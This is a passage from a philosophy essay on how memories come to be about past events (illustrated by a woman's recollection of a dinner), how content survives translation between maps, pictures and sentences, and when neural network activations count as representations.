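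The theory also implies that Clara doesn't remember the tablecloth fire, however well her image fits it, because the fire left no memory trace. Sven Bernecker, in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017), would call this confabulation, which is producing something that seems like a memory but isn't one. He argues that a confabulation can be true, and that the person can even be justified in believing it, but that it lacks the right causal history. Kourken Michaelian objects in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016) that this doesn't distinguish an accurate confabulation from relearning, since someone who relearns an event from a diary has no trace of it either.

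Memories of dreams are harder for the causal theory to explain. Clara's dream may have left a trace, so the theory can explain how she remembers having had a dream. But Werning and Liefke point out in *Remembering Dreams* that the things people dream of typically don't exist and so can't cause anything. The theory therefore has no obvious way to explain how she remembers the waiter in her dream.

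### When one memory draws on two events

The causal theory gives a simple answer about the March dinner only if the trace leads back to that dinner alone. Much psychological research suggests that people build a memory out of several sources when they recall it. *Two Informational Theories of Memory* (Dantas 2020) discusses a 1992 experiment in which Mark Reinitz and colleagues showed each of 48 people six line drawings of faces. The participants then looked at eight faces and said whether they had studied each one. They said yes to 71 per cent of the faces they had studied, 52 per cent of faces that combined the features of two studied faces, 19 per cent of faces that combined one studied face with new features, and 13 per cent of entirely new faces.

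A person could answer "yes" without having a composite face in mind, since a face might seem familiar merely because all its features do. But people also report memories without being prompted by a picture. After hearing a list that included "queen", "crown" and "throne", participants in a study by Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott often said they remembered hearing "king", which was not on the list.

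Dantas uses the composite faces to argue against the assumption that each memory has exactly one target. If a composite takes half its features from face A and half from face B, there is no reason to call it a distorted memory of A instead of B. Bernecker's version of the causal theory requires that the person would not have had the memory without the earlier experience. But someone who had studied only B might still have accepted the composite, and so might someone who had studied only A. Neither face meets the requirement, so the theory implies that the person is confabulating. Dantas finds this unreasonable because the same response would have counted as a distorted memory of A if the person had studied only A, and studying one more face should not turn a distorted memory into a confabulation.

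Dantas therefore allows a memory to have several targets, even though it seems to be of only one. Clara's image could be an inaccurate memory of both March and May. This seems right for a face that is half A and half B, but less so for Clara's image. On reflection, she would probably say that she was thinking of the night Pablo told her his news and had pictured the tray in the wrong place.

An image can take its content from several sources without being about all of them. Michelangelo's Sibyl has some of a male model's anatomy but is not a picture of him. Openshaw, in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*, discusses a similar memory case from Jordi Fernández, who imagines remembering his father shooting a rabbit. In the image his father wears a belt with a silver buckle, which Fernández could not have seen from where he stood. He still seems to be remembering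 the shooting, whether or not he counts as remembering the buckle. Likewise, a causal theorist can accept that the tray in Clara's image came from May and still hold that the image is of the March event, as long as some part of the trace comes only from March.

However, the traces may not be separate. Many researchers think the brain stores memories in overlapping patterns of connections, so the May dinner would have altered some of the connections that the March dinner had already altered. Philosophers call a trace "promiscuous" if it comes from several events in this way. If Clara's trace is promiscuous, following it back to its causes will not identify a single dinner.

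### A file with a stable index

In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski argues that a trace can keep pointing to one event while its contents change. A mental file is a representation that stands for one individual and collects information about it. In François Recanati's version, the contact a file is based on determines which individual it is about, even if the information in it is wrong. A person might have one file for a woman across the room and another for the author of *White Teeth* without realising that they are the same woman. The person could then believe, without being irrational, that the woman across the room is wearing green and that the author never wears green.

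Andonovski proposes that engrams are files for events. Each has a stable index in the hippocampus, which may work as a simple pointer to the event. A pattern spread across the cortex represents the event's properties. Andonovski offers this as an empirical hypothesis about memory for events, not about all thought about individuals. Researchers can now use light to track and control the activity of single neurons, which gives them some means of testing the hypothesis.

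On this view, Clara's image is of the March dinner if her brain is using the index from March, and the tray is an entry in the wrong file. The file would still be about March even if years of retelling had replaced most of its contents with details from May, because fit doesn't determine which dinner the image is of. But the words "dinner with Pablo" might activate the March and May indexes together, and her brain might combine what it retrieved through each. The file theory would then need another rule to avoid giving the image two referents. Still, it turns a puzzle about mixed traces into a question about which indexes are active, which experiments might answer.

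Other work on the brain suggests a similar division of labour. According to *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* (2024), a cue selects a trace, and the person then constructs a scene around it, using general knowledge to fill in details they hadn't attended to. Rugg and Renoult (2025) also hold that a memory must be causally connected to a past event, although the retrieved information may determine only part of its content. Both accounts are compatible with Andonovski's index, but neither needs the trace to have a separate part that picks out the event.

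The theory has less definite implications for the dream. A dream is an experience, so it could presumably open a file, but there was no dinner for the file to be about. The file would be about the dreaming or about nothing. In the tablecloth case, no file came from the fire. Recanati allows files based on what other people say, so the brother's story may have opened one, but the source of that file is his invention, not the fire.

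### Reference borrowed from the experience

Werning and Liefke also think that remembering requires a trace, but they deny that the trace represents anything. Martin and Deutscher had required it to be a "structural analogue" of the event, meaning that its structure matches the event's. Werning and Liefke object that this would make the brain store the same regularities over and over. Clara knows what the restaurant looks like, so she doesn't need twelve separate records of its lamps.

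On Werning and Liefke's account, the trace keeps only a sparse fragment of the neural activity from the experience. When Clara remembers, her brain constructs a scene from general knowledge, and the fragment constrains that scene, much as signals from the eyes correct the brain's predictions about what she is seeing. The fragment also links the memory to one earlier experience, and the memory is about whatever that experience was about. They call this parasitic reference.

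In a simplified form of their notation, e is the earlier experience and ω(e) is the scene it presented, whether real or not. The memory takes the things it is about from the scene

w₁ = ω(e)

and ascribes properties to them in a scene w₂, which is how the person now remembers things. If w₂ = w₁, the memory is correct. If w₂ ≠ w₁, the person is misremembering.

This works well for dreams. Suppose the waiter in Clara's dream had a beard, and she now pictures him clean-shaven. She is wrong about the man who has a beard in the dream, not about a real waiter, since there wasn't one. Her image isn't contradictory either, since she doesn't picture him as both bearded and clean-shaven. To state her mistake, we have to identify the man in w₁ and describe his face in w₂.

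Werning and Liefke use "refer" broadly, so that a person can refer to something that doesn't exist. Anyone who thinks that reference requires an existing object will say that Clara only seems to refer to the waiter. Werning and Liefke don't explain how the dream came to be about him, and leave that to whichever theory of experience turns out to be right.

Like the causal theory, they say that Clara is confabulating in the tablecloth case, because her image doesn't depend on her experience of the fire. This answer requires the trace. Clara did once have an experience that presented the scene, so the formula alone would not exclude her image.

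The March dinner is a harder case for Werning and Liefke. If the fragment comes from March, the image inherits its reference from what Clara experienced that evening, and the tray is an error. But they assume that the trace identifies a single experience, and promiscuous traces put that assumption in doubt. If fragments from March and May both shape the scene, we don't know which experience to substitute for e.

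### Reliability instead of a trace

Michaelian's simulation theory drops the requirement of a trace. People seem to use much the same brain system to remember the past and to imagine the future, and future events can't have left traces. Michaelian concludes that remembering is a kind of imagining. On this theory, a person remembers if a properly working system that tends to produce accurate results constructs a representation of an event in their past. The evidence for a single system is in dispute. *Eliminating episodic memory* (Andonovski et al., 2024) surveys findings that still point to mechanisms specific to memory.

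Simulationists don't appeal to traces, so they need another way to say which event a memory is of. Michaelian first suggested that the cue determines it. On this view, if Pablo asks, "Do you remember when I told you about the wedding?", the memory is of the March dinner because that is the event he asked about. Openshaw and Michaelian now reject this answer. Many memories come to mind without any obvious cue, and a person who tries to recall one dinner can end up recalling another, which would be impossible if the cue fixed the reference.

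They turn instead to the philosopher Imogen Dickie, who holds that a body of beliefs is about a thing if the believer would be unlucky to get its properties wrong and not merely lucky to get them right. Applied to memory, this becomes the condition that

there is some event e such that, given how the system constructed the image on this occasion, for a general range of the features the image presents, it would not easily present a feature if e lacked it.

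A trace can make an image reliable in this way, but so can other things. Suppose you read in your notes that you talked with a colleague at the office last year, and you have lost any trace of the conversation. You might still picture the occasion reliably, because you know the office and how your colleague tends to think and talk. Openshaw and Michaelian count this as remembering that conversation, while a causal theorist would call it working out what must have happened.

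The condition covers only "a general range" of features because people can remember an event and get details wrong. If Sally pictures Alice in a blue jumper at last week's dinner when the jumper was green, she is still remembering that dinner. But if she pictures the wrong restaurant or the wrong city, Openshaw and Michaelian think her image may not be of any dinner, because place usually matters a lot, as do the people present, what they did, and anything important to the person remembering. This makes some large mistakes about a remembered event impossible, though it seems natural to say that Sally is remembering last week's dinner and is badly wrong about where it was.

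Clara's case needs the weights, because March and May match her image equally well. Pablo's engagement presumably matters more to her than the tray, so the image is of March. But suppose the waiter cut his hand on the glass and is suing the restaurant, and his lawyer asks Clara to be a witness. The tray now matters more, so the image should be of May, even if neither the image nor the way her brain produced it has changed. Openshaw and Michaelian accept that the conditions for reference might vary with a person's concerns. They also say that their account needn't settle every hard case, just as theories of knowledge needn't say exactly how close a mistake must be to count as a near miss. That excuses some vagueness, but it is still hard to believe that the lawyer's request could change which evening Clara's image is of.

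Openshaw and Michaelian think that if Clara mistakes her dream for a real dinner, her image may have no referent, because she is wrong about its source. If she knows it was a dream, their condition still requires an event in her past with the right features, and the dinner never happened. They would probably also say that her image of the burning tablecloth has no referent, because it fits the fire only by luck. The causal theory also implies this, but for a different reason. If Clara instead worked out what happened from a scorch mark and old photographs, and came to picture it reliably, Openshaw and Michaelian could allow that she remembers the fire, but a causal theorist could not.

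Openshaw and Michaelian also claim an advantage over causal theories in explaining patients who confabulate about real events. One patient, asked about last Christmas, said that she had helped her mother cook lunch, although her mother had died 15 years earlier. They suggest that her memory system was malfunctioning but that her image may still have been of real Christmases long ago. For a causal theorist, an image that comes from a real event through a memory trace is a memory, so it can't also be a confabulation. Causal theorists can reply that the patient was remembering an old Christmas and got the date wrong, which seems at least as natural a description.

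Openshaw suggests that these theories conflict less than people think, because they answer different questions. Simulationism is about the process of remembering, and the causal theory is about what it takes to refer to a past event. So someone could accept that Clara's brain simulates a dinner and still hold that a trace determines which dinner it is.

### Whether an image can show an engagement

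Openshaw and Michaelian's condition concerns which features an image presents, not how it presents them. *Reference and Representational Formats in Episodic Memory* (2026) argues that simulationists must specify both. It distinguishes three possible formats for memories. A propositional memory explicitly ascribes properties to an event, as a sentence does, and the condition suits it well. A depictive memory encodes spatial and visual features, and an analog memory varies with some magnitude. Neither can ascribe emotional or conceptual properties by itself.

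If Clara's image is purely visual, it can show Pablo leaning forward and smiling, but not that he is engaged. Yet his engagement is the only feature that favours March over May.

The paper proposes to amend the condition by dividing the properties into two groups. The system that constructs the memory fixes some of them, such as where Pablo is sitting. The others, which the paper calls interpretive properties, depend on reliable processes that interpret the system's output. The paper also replaces a simple test of truth with degrees of accuracy for depictive (picture-like) and analog memories.

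The amendment saves the condition but brings back an idea Openshaw and Michaelian had rejected, that a memory gets its referent only when the person interprets it. They rejected it because if the system's output were not yet about anything, nobody could say how accurate the system was. The amendment leaves only certain properties to interpretation, but in Clara's case those properties determine which dinner the image is of.

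A memory might also combine formats. According to *Episodic representation* (2022), people remember events with models that replicate an event's structure in space and time and also contain language-like representations of the people involved and their properties. Pablo's engagement could then be part of the memory itself. This would help simulationists, but they would be relying on a claim about format that isn't part of their theory of reference.

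### What Clara does with the image

Barkasi (2024), in *Consumer-side reference through promiscuous memory traces*, argues that how a memory came about can never be enough to fix its referent. Other philosophers have tried to solve the problem of promiscuous traces by finding a causal link that leads back to only one event. Barkasi argues that these attempts fail, and that what a memory is of must depend at least partly on how the person uses it. The paper also outlines two theories on which only use matters. One draws on Dickie, and the other on Ruth Millikan, who holds, roughly, that a sign is about whatever has to be the case for its users to succeed in the normal way.

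Clara might use her image to work out how long Pablo has been engaged, or to remind him of what he said about the wedding. What happened in March would explain her success, so the image is of the March event. If she uses it to testify about the tray, her success depends on what happened in May, so the image is of that event instead. The same shift was a problem for Openshaw and Michaelian, whose theory already involves use because it appeals to a person's present concerns. A use-based theory at least gives a reason to expect the shift. But many images come and go without the person using them, and a use-based theory would have to determine what those are of by considering how the person would have used them.

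On this theory, Clara's image of the dream is presumably not an image of any real dinner. She can describe the dream to Pablo successfully, but no past dinner explains her success, and if she thanked him for paying the bill, he would be puzzled.

The tablecloth is a harder test. Suppose Clara has a scar on her wrist and concludes from her image that she got it in the fire. She is right because the fire did cause the scar, so the image might seem to be of the fire after all. Dickie's approach can rule this out because Clara is merely lucky. Millikan's can rule it out because believing a made-up story isn't the normal way for a memory to lead to the truth. But the normal way is presumably to retain something from the event itself, and that explanation relies on traces again. A theory based purely on use would have to explain the normal way without them.

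## What survives translation between maps, pictures and sentences

When Clara tells Pablo about the dinner she remembers, she turns an image into sentences. If she says "You told me your news, and a waiter dropped a tray", she leaves out which side of the table the waiter was on, although her image may show it. If she adds "in March", she specifies which dinner she means, which her image alone may not do.

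A translation between formats can keep or lose three things: the possibilities the original ruled out, the individuals it was about, and the ease of drawing conclusions from it. If the translation rules out the same possibilities, both versions are accurate in exactly the same circumstances. Even so, a reader may work something out quickly from one version and only slowly from the other. A translation can keep any of the three while losing another, which also matters to researchers who put a network's activations into words.

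### Ten towns in 45 sentences

Suppose a map of a flat region, drawn to scale with north at the top, shows ten towns as labelled dots. A clerk measures the straight-line distance between each pair of towns and writes it in a sentence, such as "A is 4 km from B". There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the clerk writes 45 sentences.

Someone who has only the list can redraw the map. They put A anywhere on a blank sheet, and B anywhere at the right distance from A. The distances from C to A and B then leave two positions for C, one on each side of the line through A and B, and either fits the list. If A, B and C don't lie on one line, each remaining town can be placed using its distances from those three. So 1 + 2 + (7 × 3) = 24 of the sentences determine the layout, and the other 21 follow from them.

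The redrawn map may be rotated, shifted on the sheet or mirrored. Suppose B is 4 km east of A, and C is 3 km north of A. Then B and C are 5 km apart. All three distances would be the same if C were 3 km south of A, or if the whole group were turned upside down. The list allows these arrangements, although the original map ruled them out. The clerk could fix this by adding two sentences. "B is due east of A" fixes the angle, and "C is north of A" then rules out the mirror image. If the original map had a grid of latitude and longitude, it also showed where the towns are on the Earth. Even the longer list would allow all ten towns to lie 100 km further west.

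The list is about the same towns as the map because the clerk copied their names. If the clerk instead writes "the largest town" for "A", believing that A is the largest when D actually is, then "The largest town is 4 km from B" is about D. It is probably false, even though the map was right about A. If the clerk replaces every name with "a town", the result is a claim that some ten towns have this layout, which is not about any particular towns.

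It also rules out less, since it would be true if ten other towns had the same layout. Losing the information about which individuals are represented usually changes which possibilities are ruled out, but not always. "Toledo is Toledo" and "Segovia is Segovia" are about different cities, but both are true in every possible situation, so neither rules anything out.

The list and the map also differ in how they go wrong. If a surveyor finds that A is in the wrong place, the mapmaker moves one dot, but the clerk may have to change as many as nine sentences, one for each of the other towns. If the clerk changes the distance from A to B to 9 km and forgets the rest, the direct route from A to B is longer on the list than the 8 km route through C, which is impossible. A mapmaker working to scale on a flat sheet can't make this kind of error, even by putting towns in the wrong places.

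### A sentence for every picture

A labelled map already contains names and, on some philosophers' views, predicates. Most pictures contain no words, so a translator has to find all of them. Sober (1976), in *Mental Representations*, proposes a way to do this. A function I takes a picture p and gives a sentence I(p) that is true in exactly the situations that p fits. Every such sentence has roughly the form

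there are things x, y, … such that x is F and y is G and …, and there is a point of view from which they are arranged like this.

For a landscape, the sentence might begin "There is a tree in a meadow" and go on to describe the tree and the meadow.

A sentence that translates a picture can say too little or too much. If the sentence for a portrait of Napoleon said only that something projects onto the canvas, scraps of cloth and plastic hung in the right places would make it true. If it named him, it would include something people could not get from the picture just by knowing how to read pictures. Sober's answer is that the sentence contains what people can infer using only their shared skill with pictures, such as that there is a man in a three-cornered hat. As a test, he suggests asking people with this skill to name whoever appears in a wide range of pictures. Their success would vary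 with what else they knew, so he concludes that names are not part of the skill.

Sober's procedure therefore deliberately leaves out which individual the picture is of. A man who looked exactly like Napoleon would make the sentence true. Sober still thinks the portrait represents Napoleon, but because of a causal connection between the man and the picture, which I(p) does not record. To keep everything, a translator would have to add a note to the sentence identifying whom the picture is of.

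Sober also looks for pictorial versions of the ways sentences combine. A whole picture usually implies what a cropped part of it shows, just as "p and q" implies "p". Putting two pictures side by side is close to joining two sentences with "and", but it usually adds that one scene is to the right of the other. It also makes their relative size matter. Enlarging a picture of a horse doesn't change the sentence that translates it, but placing the enlargement next to a picture of a man can make the combined picture show a giant horse.

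He finds nothing in pictures that works like "not" or "or". A painter can show that something isn't a river only by showing something else there, such as a basketball. A painter also can't show merely that there is a fire engine, because viewers could not recognise it unless the picture showed some of its parts. So many sentences would have no equivalent picture, even if every picture had an equivalent sentence.

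### Pictures that outnumber sentences

Sober concludes that some pictures don't have an equivalent sentence either. An English sentence is a finite string of letters, so in principle one could put all English sentences in a numbered list. In many systems of depiction, though, the ratio between two lengths in the picture represents the ratio between the lengths of two things in the scene. Each ratio gives the picture a different content, and there are too many ratios to list this way, just as there are too many points on a line. So most such pictures have no exact English translation. Someone could lay a grid over a drawing and list the squares each line passes through, but this would lose some precision.

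Kitcher and Varzi (2000), in *Some Pictures Are Worth 2ℵ0 Sentences*, use the same fact to correct the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words. The number in their title, 2 to the power ℵ₀ (aleph-null), is the number of points on a line. Their example is a bare outline of Manhattan with a pointer to the north. Any piece of the outline, however short, stands for a piece of the shoreline, and any two pieces give a direction from one place to another. Almost all of these directions are slightly wrong, because no surveyor gets an angle exactly right. But readers normally take a map to be right only within some margin, so Kitcher and Varzi state what it tells them as

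P₁ is within φ degrees of the direction θ from P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are short pieces of shoreline. On a good map, 2 to the power ℵ₀ sentences like this are true.

These sentences belong to an idealised language in which pieces of the outline serve as names, since English doesn't have that many sentences. A printed map is only a finite number of dots, but Kitcher and Varzi reply that the margin φ can still take any value on a continuous scale, so the map yields just as many true sentences. That is correct, but it makes the number less impressive. If one place is within 1 degree of due north of another, it is also within 1.1 degrees and 1.11 degrees, and these further sentences rule out nothing new. The clerk's list also had 21 sentences that followed from the other 24.

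For most purposes the loss of precision hardly matters. The clerk can give distances to the nearest metre or millimetre, and the list soon records differences too small for anyone to see. Some pictures need no approximation. Sober points out that a black-and-white newspaper photograph uses only a limited number of greys, and that slight differences in the ink between two patches have no meaning. He also thinks that the brain works in discrete steps, so any pictures in the mind would be of this kind, and would amount to sentences in a language without "not" or "or".

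### A clause for every pixel

A digital image can be translated exactly into a sentence. Suppose the image has 1,000 rows of 1,000 pixels, and each pixel can have any of 256³ = 16,777,216 colours. A sentence with a million clauses can give the colour of every pixel, and anyone can reproduce the image perfectly from it.

However, this sentence describes the image, not what the image shows. It rules out other arrangements of pixels but nothing about Toledo, since a photograph of a film-set copy of the city could yield the same million clauses. To make the sentence describe a scene, a translator has to apply the system of depiction and rewrite each clause as something like "light of this colour reaches the viewpoint from this direction".

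The rewritten sentence gives roughly what Kulvicki calls skeletal content, which doesn't specify that one of the things shown is a cathedral. In Sober's terms, its content is only that something projects this picture. A viewer has to recognise a cathedral to add that detail, and identifying it as the cathedral of Toledo requires knowing where the photograph came from. The sentence that is easiest to write therefore keeps every detail of the vehicle but does little to translate the content.

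### Describing a content or expressing it

Even if a sentence fitted exactly the same scenes as a picture, Tim Crane would deny that it expresses the picture's content. According to Grzankowski's *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, Crane accepts that for any picture, some sentence describes its content, but holds that describing a content is not expressing it. For instance, "This is the content of this picture" describes a content, but someone who hasn't seen the picture would learn nothing about that content from the sentence.

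The translator's sentence is far more informative than that example. If contents are just sets of scenes, the sentence also expresses the content. If contents also have an inner structure, Crane has a stronger case, because the sentence joins a great many clauses in some order, and nothing in the picture corresponds to that order.

Crane argues in *Is perception a propositional attitude?* that an experience can be accurate or inaccurate without having propositional content. He and Mark Sainsbury support this partly by comparing experiences with pictures. Someone can hold up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and say "This is not how it was", but the words express the denial. Since any proposition can be negated and no picture is the negation of David's, they conclude that pictures don't have propositional content. Richard Heck similarly asks why no map presents Boston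 as being either the way his own mental map has it or the way his wife's does.

Grzankowski accepts that pictures can't depict negative facts. A painter who makes a tomato red hasn't depicted it as not green, because the same red patch would then also depict endless other negative facts that no viewer would think of. But he denies that anything follows about the kind of content pictures have. Some researchers have claimed that Pirahã, a language spoken in the Amazon, lacks words for certain numbers. If so, its speakers can't say that there are fifteen coins on the table, but what they do say is still propositional. Similarly, pictures may express propositions without expressing negative ones. This may be because depiction depends on how things look, and negative facts have no appearance.

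This seems a good answer, because Crane and Sainsbury move from what people can do with a vehicle to what kind of content it has. Grzankowski then tries to use their example against them. He argues that if "This is not how it was" negates what David's picture shows, the picture must supply something that can be negated, and only propositions can be. He anticipates the reply that "this" refers to a content of some other kind and "how it was" ascribes a property to it, so the only proposition is the speaker's own. In response, he imagines people looking at a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. One of them doubts it, and another says "That's possible". He argues that "that" must stand for a proposition here, because what is possible is that something is true.

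The example is less decisive than it looks, because people could also say "That's possible" about the plan of a house that has no chosen site, meaning that someone could build a house like that. If Gregory is right that a picture only characterises things as looking a certain way, the remark about the jump could mean that something could look that way. The speaker would then have expressed a complete proposition, but only part of it would have come from the picture.

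Translation may not be able to settle whether a picture has propositional content. Gregory deliberately leaves open whether there are propositions that pictures can express and words can't. If there are, a picture could be impossible to put into words and still have propositional content.

### Equal information, unequal work

Even a translation that loses no information can be much harder to use than the original. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations "informationally equivalent" if the same conclusions can be inferred from both. The representations are also "computationally equivalent" if the same conclusions follow quickly and easily from what is explicit in each.

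Once the clerk has added the two sentences about direction, the list and a map without a grid are informationally equivalent, because they give the same information about the ten towns. They are not computationally equivalent, because which one is easier to use depends on the question. A reader of the map can see at a glance which towns lie inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, while a reader of the list has to calculate it and would find it easier to draw the map first. The list gives the distance from A to H directly, while a reader of the map has to measure it with a ruler.

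The pulley problem mentioned earlier shows where the extra work can come from. Two weights hang in balance from a system of ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio between the weights. If the first weight is 1 unit, the tensions in the successive ropes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The second weight hangs from two ropes with tensions of 1 and 4, so it is 5 units. The program that Larkin and Simon describe makes the same seven inferences whether the facts are in a list or a diagram, but it has to do more work to find the facts in the list. For the last inference alone, it has to look at 31 items, because it worked out one of the two tensions much earlier and also has to check that no third rope holds the weight. In the diagram, everything attached to the weight is stored in one place.

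The list's total of 138 search steps assumes that the program reads it item by item, and an index would reduce the number. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, argues that Simon's method always compares representations together with a way of using them. He imagines a university that shelves its paper files by student number. When a student forgets the number, the archivists have to go through every file. Shelving the files by name would solve this, but adding a new file would then take longer. The archivists could instead leave the files in place and write an alphabetical index, and the administrators wouldn't notice the difference. This is close to Anderson's point that we can't predict anything from a format without the processes that use it.

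What the reader has learned also matters. Larkin and Simon observe that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic has great difficulty reading it in Roman letters. Changing the alphabet preserves the words, and so the possibilities and the individuals, but it slows the reader down. They give a similar explanation of why physics students "refuse to draw diagrams", as their professors complain. Students who haven't learned to make physical inferences from a diagram gain little by drawing one.

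### From a globe to a flat map

Translations that involve no words also lose content. For example, a flat map can't show all the distances on a globe at a single scale. The North Pole is about 10,000 km from every point on the equator, including the three at longitudes 0°, 90° east and 180°. The point at 90° is also 10,000 km from each of the other two, which are 20,000 km apart. On a flat map drawn to scale, the only point 10,000 km from both of those two is the one halfway between them. The pole and the point at 90° would therefore have to be at the same spot on the map, although they are 10,000 km apart on the globe.

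Mapmakers therefore have to choose what to keep. Gerardus Mercator's projection, from 1569, keeps angles, so that a ship on a constant compass bearing follows a straight line on the map. The circle of latitude at angle L is only cos L times as long as the equator, but the map draws it just as long. This stretches everything there from east to west by

1 / cos L

and, to keep the angles right, the map stretches it equally from north to south. At 60°, cos L is ½, so lengths double and areas quadruple relative to the equator. A small island at that latitude takes up as much paper as an island on the equator with four times its area. At the poles the factor becomes infinite, so no Mercator map can show them at all.

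For the places the map does show, however, the information is mostly just less convenient to use. A reader who knows the projection can work out the latitude and longitude of any point and calculate its true distance from any other. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the globe and the map are informationally equivalent for those places but not computationally equivalent. Readers who assume that the scale is the same everywhere misunderstand the system, like someone who takes the green stripe in Matisse's portrait for a birthmark. They may conclude that Greenland is about as large as Africa, which is about 14 times larger.

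The London Underground map loses information about where stations are, and no formula can restore it. As Kitcher and Varzi explain, the map shows which stations a line connects and how many stops there are between them. Notting Hill Gate is to the left of Marble Arch on the map, but a reader can't infer that it is exactly due west. The map shows the same stations as a street map but leaves open many more possibilities about where they are. Passengers accept this because it is easier to plan a journey on a diagram without the bends in the track.

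### Why some things are easier to lose

Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, distinguishes two kinds of rule for getting from a sign to its content, and the distinction helps to explain these losses. His example is a dial that shows how many gallons of water are in a tank. The dial has five settings, and people could agree to read them in either of these ways:

| Dial | Iconic rule | Symbolic rule |
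|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 gallons | 4 gallons |
| 45° | 1 gallon | 2 gallons |
| 90° | 2 gallons | 0 gallons |
| 135° | 3 gallons | 3 gallons |
| 180° | 4 gallons | 1 gallon |

Under the iconic rule, the number of gallons is always the dial's angle divided by 45. The symbolic rule is a list that pairs each setting with an amount, and the amount cannot be calculated from the setting. Someone who has learned only what 0° and 45° mean can work out what 90° means under the iconic rule but not under the symbolic one.

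Two systems can pair the same signs with the same contents and still differ in how users get from sign to content. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) describes two maps that use 100 shades of red for 100 population densities. On one, a darker shade means a denser population. On the other, the mapmaker assigned densities to shades one at a time and happened to produce the same pairs. Translating from the first system to the second would preserve all the possibilities and places, but a reader who came across a new shade could no longer tell what density it stood for.

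Greenberg holds that sentences are symbolic in both their words and the rules that combine them, while maps and pictures arrange their parts by an iconic rule. On the map of the ten towns, the same rule applies to the position of every dot, so placing a dot fixes its distance and direction from all the others. The clerk had to state each relation separately. Anything the clerk didn't think to state, such as which way was north, was lost. The clerk could also change one sentence without changing the rest, so the sentences could come to contradict each other.

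Translating a sentence into a picture or diagram tends to add content. An artist who turns "There is a cube" into a picture has to put the cube in some direction from the viewpoint and give it some apparent shape. Greenberg makes the same point about diagrams that use circles for sets. Anyone who draws two overlapping circles has to show whether they overlap completely or only in part, but a sentence can leave this open.

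These extra commitments come from the structure of the sign as well as from the rule. Anyone who marks one event as later than another on a timeline must also place it before, after or level with every other event there. In a network of dots joined by arrows, they can add one arrow to show the same order and leave the rest open. The Underground map is partly like such a network, so it can show connections without showing directions.

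Iconic rules also cover a limited range of content. The dial's rule covers only volumes of water, and a picture's rule covers only things like positions and colours. A language can add a word for anything, including "not", but people have to learn its words one by one.

Many iconic representations use names from language to identify individuals. In a seating chart, the names are symbols, but their arrangement is iconic. Anyone who turns the chart into sentences can copy the names and only has to describe the arrangement. The portrait of Napoleon has no name to copy, so a translator can't name him from the canvas alone and has to know how the portrait came about.

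## When an internal state of a machine counts as a representation

A portrait has a painter, and a map has a mapmaker and readers, but nobody decided what the numbers in a neural network activation should stand for. Nobody consults them while the network runs, either. If an activation is about anything, its content must come from something other than a maker's intentions or a reader's interpretation.

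Researchers in machine learning often call any activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that philosophers of cognitive science use the word in a stronger sense, for something that helps to explain how a system performs a task. Researchers' explanations often need this stronger sense. Suppose BERT, a language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. In the weaker sense, every activation in BERT is a representation whether or not the researcher is right. But the explanation is true only if something in the model represents "waltzes", which is a noun here, as a verb.

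### What could give an activation its content

An internal state might count as a representation because of the information it carries. A state carries information about a property if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property, as counting the rings in a stump reduces uncertainty about the tree's age. The philosopher Fred Dretske was the best-known defender of explaining content in terms of such links. On the simplest theory of this kind, a state represents whatever reliably causes it.

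Use-based theories start from a state's effects. A state in a frog's brain may represent a fly because it makes the frog snap, and snapping is the right response to a fly. Later processing plays the role that a reader plays for a map. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain that this "user" is the process that takes in the state and performs the task, so it need not be a little person inside the system. It could be the next layer, the whole network or the whole animal.

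Content might also come from selection. If evolution or training preserved a state because it tracked something, the state would represent that thing. Another possible source is structural correspondence, in which relations among a system's states match relations among the things they represent.

According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), naturalistic theories of content have converged on requiring that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information. These theories typically also appeal to a history of selection to explain how a state can be wrong.

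### A cow at night

If carrying information were enough for representation, an internal state could never misrepresent anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, explains why with a well-known example. Somebody looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. Similarly, a network might have an activation vector that is active for pictures of horses and for a dark picture of a cow. If the vector stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "horse, or cow at night", so it is correct when the picture shows a cow at night.

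Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. It also affects the search for representations. Researchers who look for a vector that is active when and only when a picture contains a horse may reject the one that represents horses, because the network sometimes makes mistakes. Or they may find it and conclude that it stands for several different things.

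How a system uses an internal state isn't enough to determine what the state represents. A frog that snaps at flies sometimes snaps at bees, and the state that makes it snap could represent "fly or bee". To call snapping at a bee a mistake, we need a reason to say that the state is supposed to represent only flies.

A history of selection could explain why some activations of an internal state count as errors. The heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. On Ruth Millikan's account, pumping is therefore the heart's function, even for a heart that has stopped. In the same way, training may have shaped a vector to be active for horses because this made the network's answers right. If so, the vector's function is to track horses, and it malfunctions when a cow activates it.

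However, history may not completely settle what a state represents. If the training pictures included no cows at night, a vector that tracked horse-shaped animals would have done just as well as one that tracked horses. The same difficulty arises with frogs. Researchers found decades ago that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls its snapping, but Baker and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether the region represents food or small moving objects.

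Training can also select for the wrong thing. Suppose careless workers labelled every dark picture of a cow "horse". Training would then have rewarded the network for responding to those cows too, so the vector's function would seem to include responding to them. One could appeal to the designers, who wanted a horse detector, and Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions. But the vector's content would then depend on what people meant the network to do, so it would be at least partly derived, like a map's.

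Language models make it especially hard to say what training selected for. If a model trained only to predict text continues a flat-earther's blog post with "the earth is flat", it has made a good prediction. The dialogue concludes that the model isn't misrepresenting anything by the standard it was trained to meet, although a reader who wanted to know the shape of the earth would call the sentence false.

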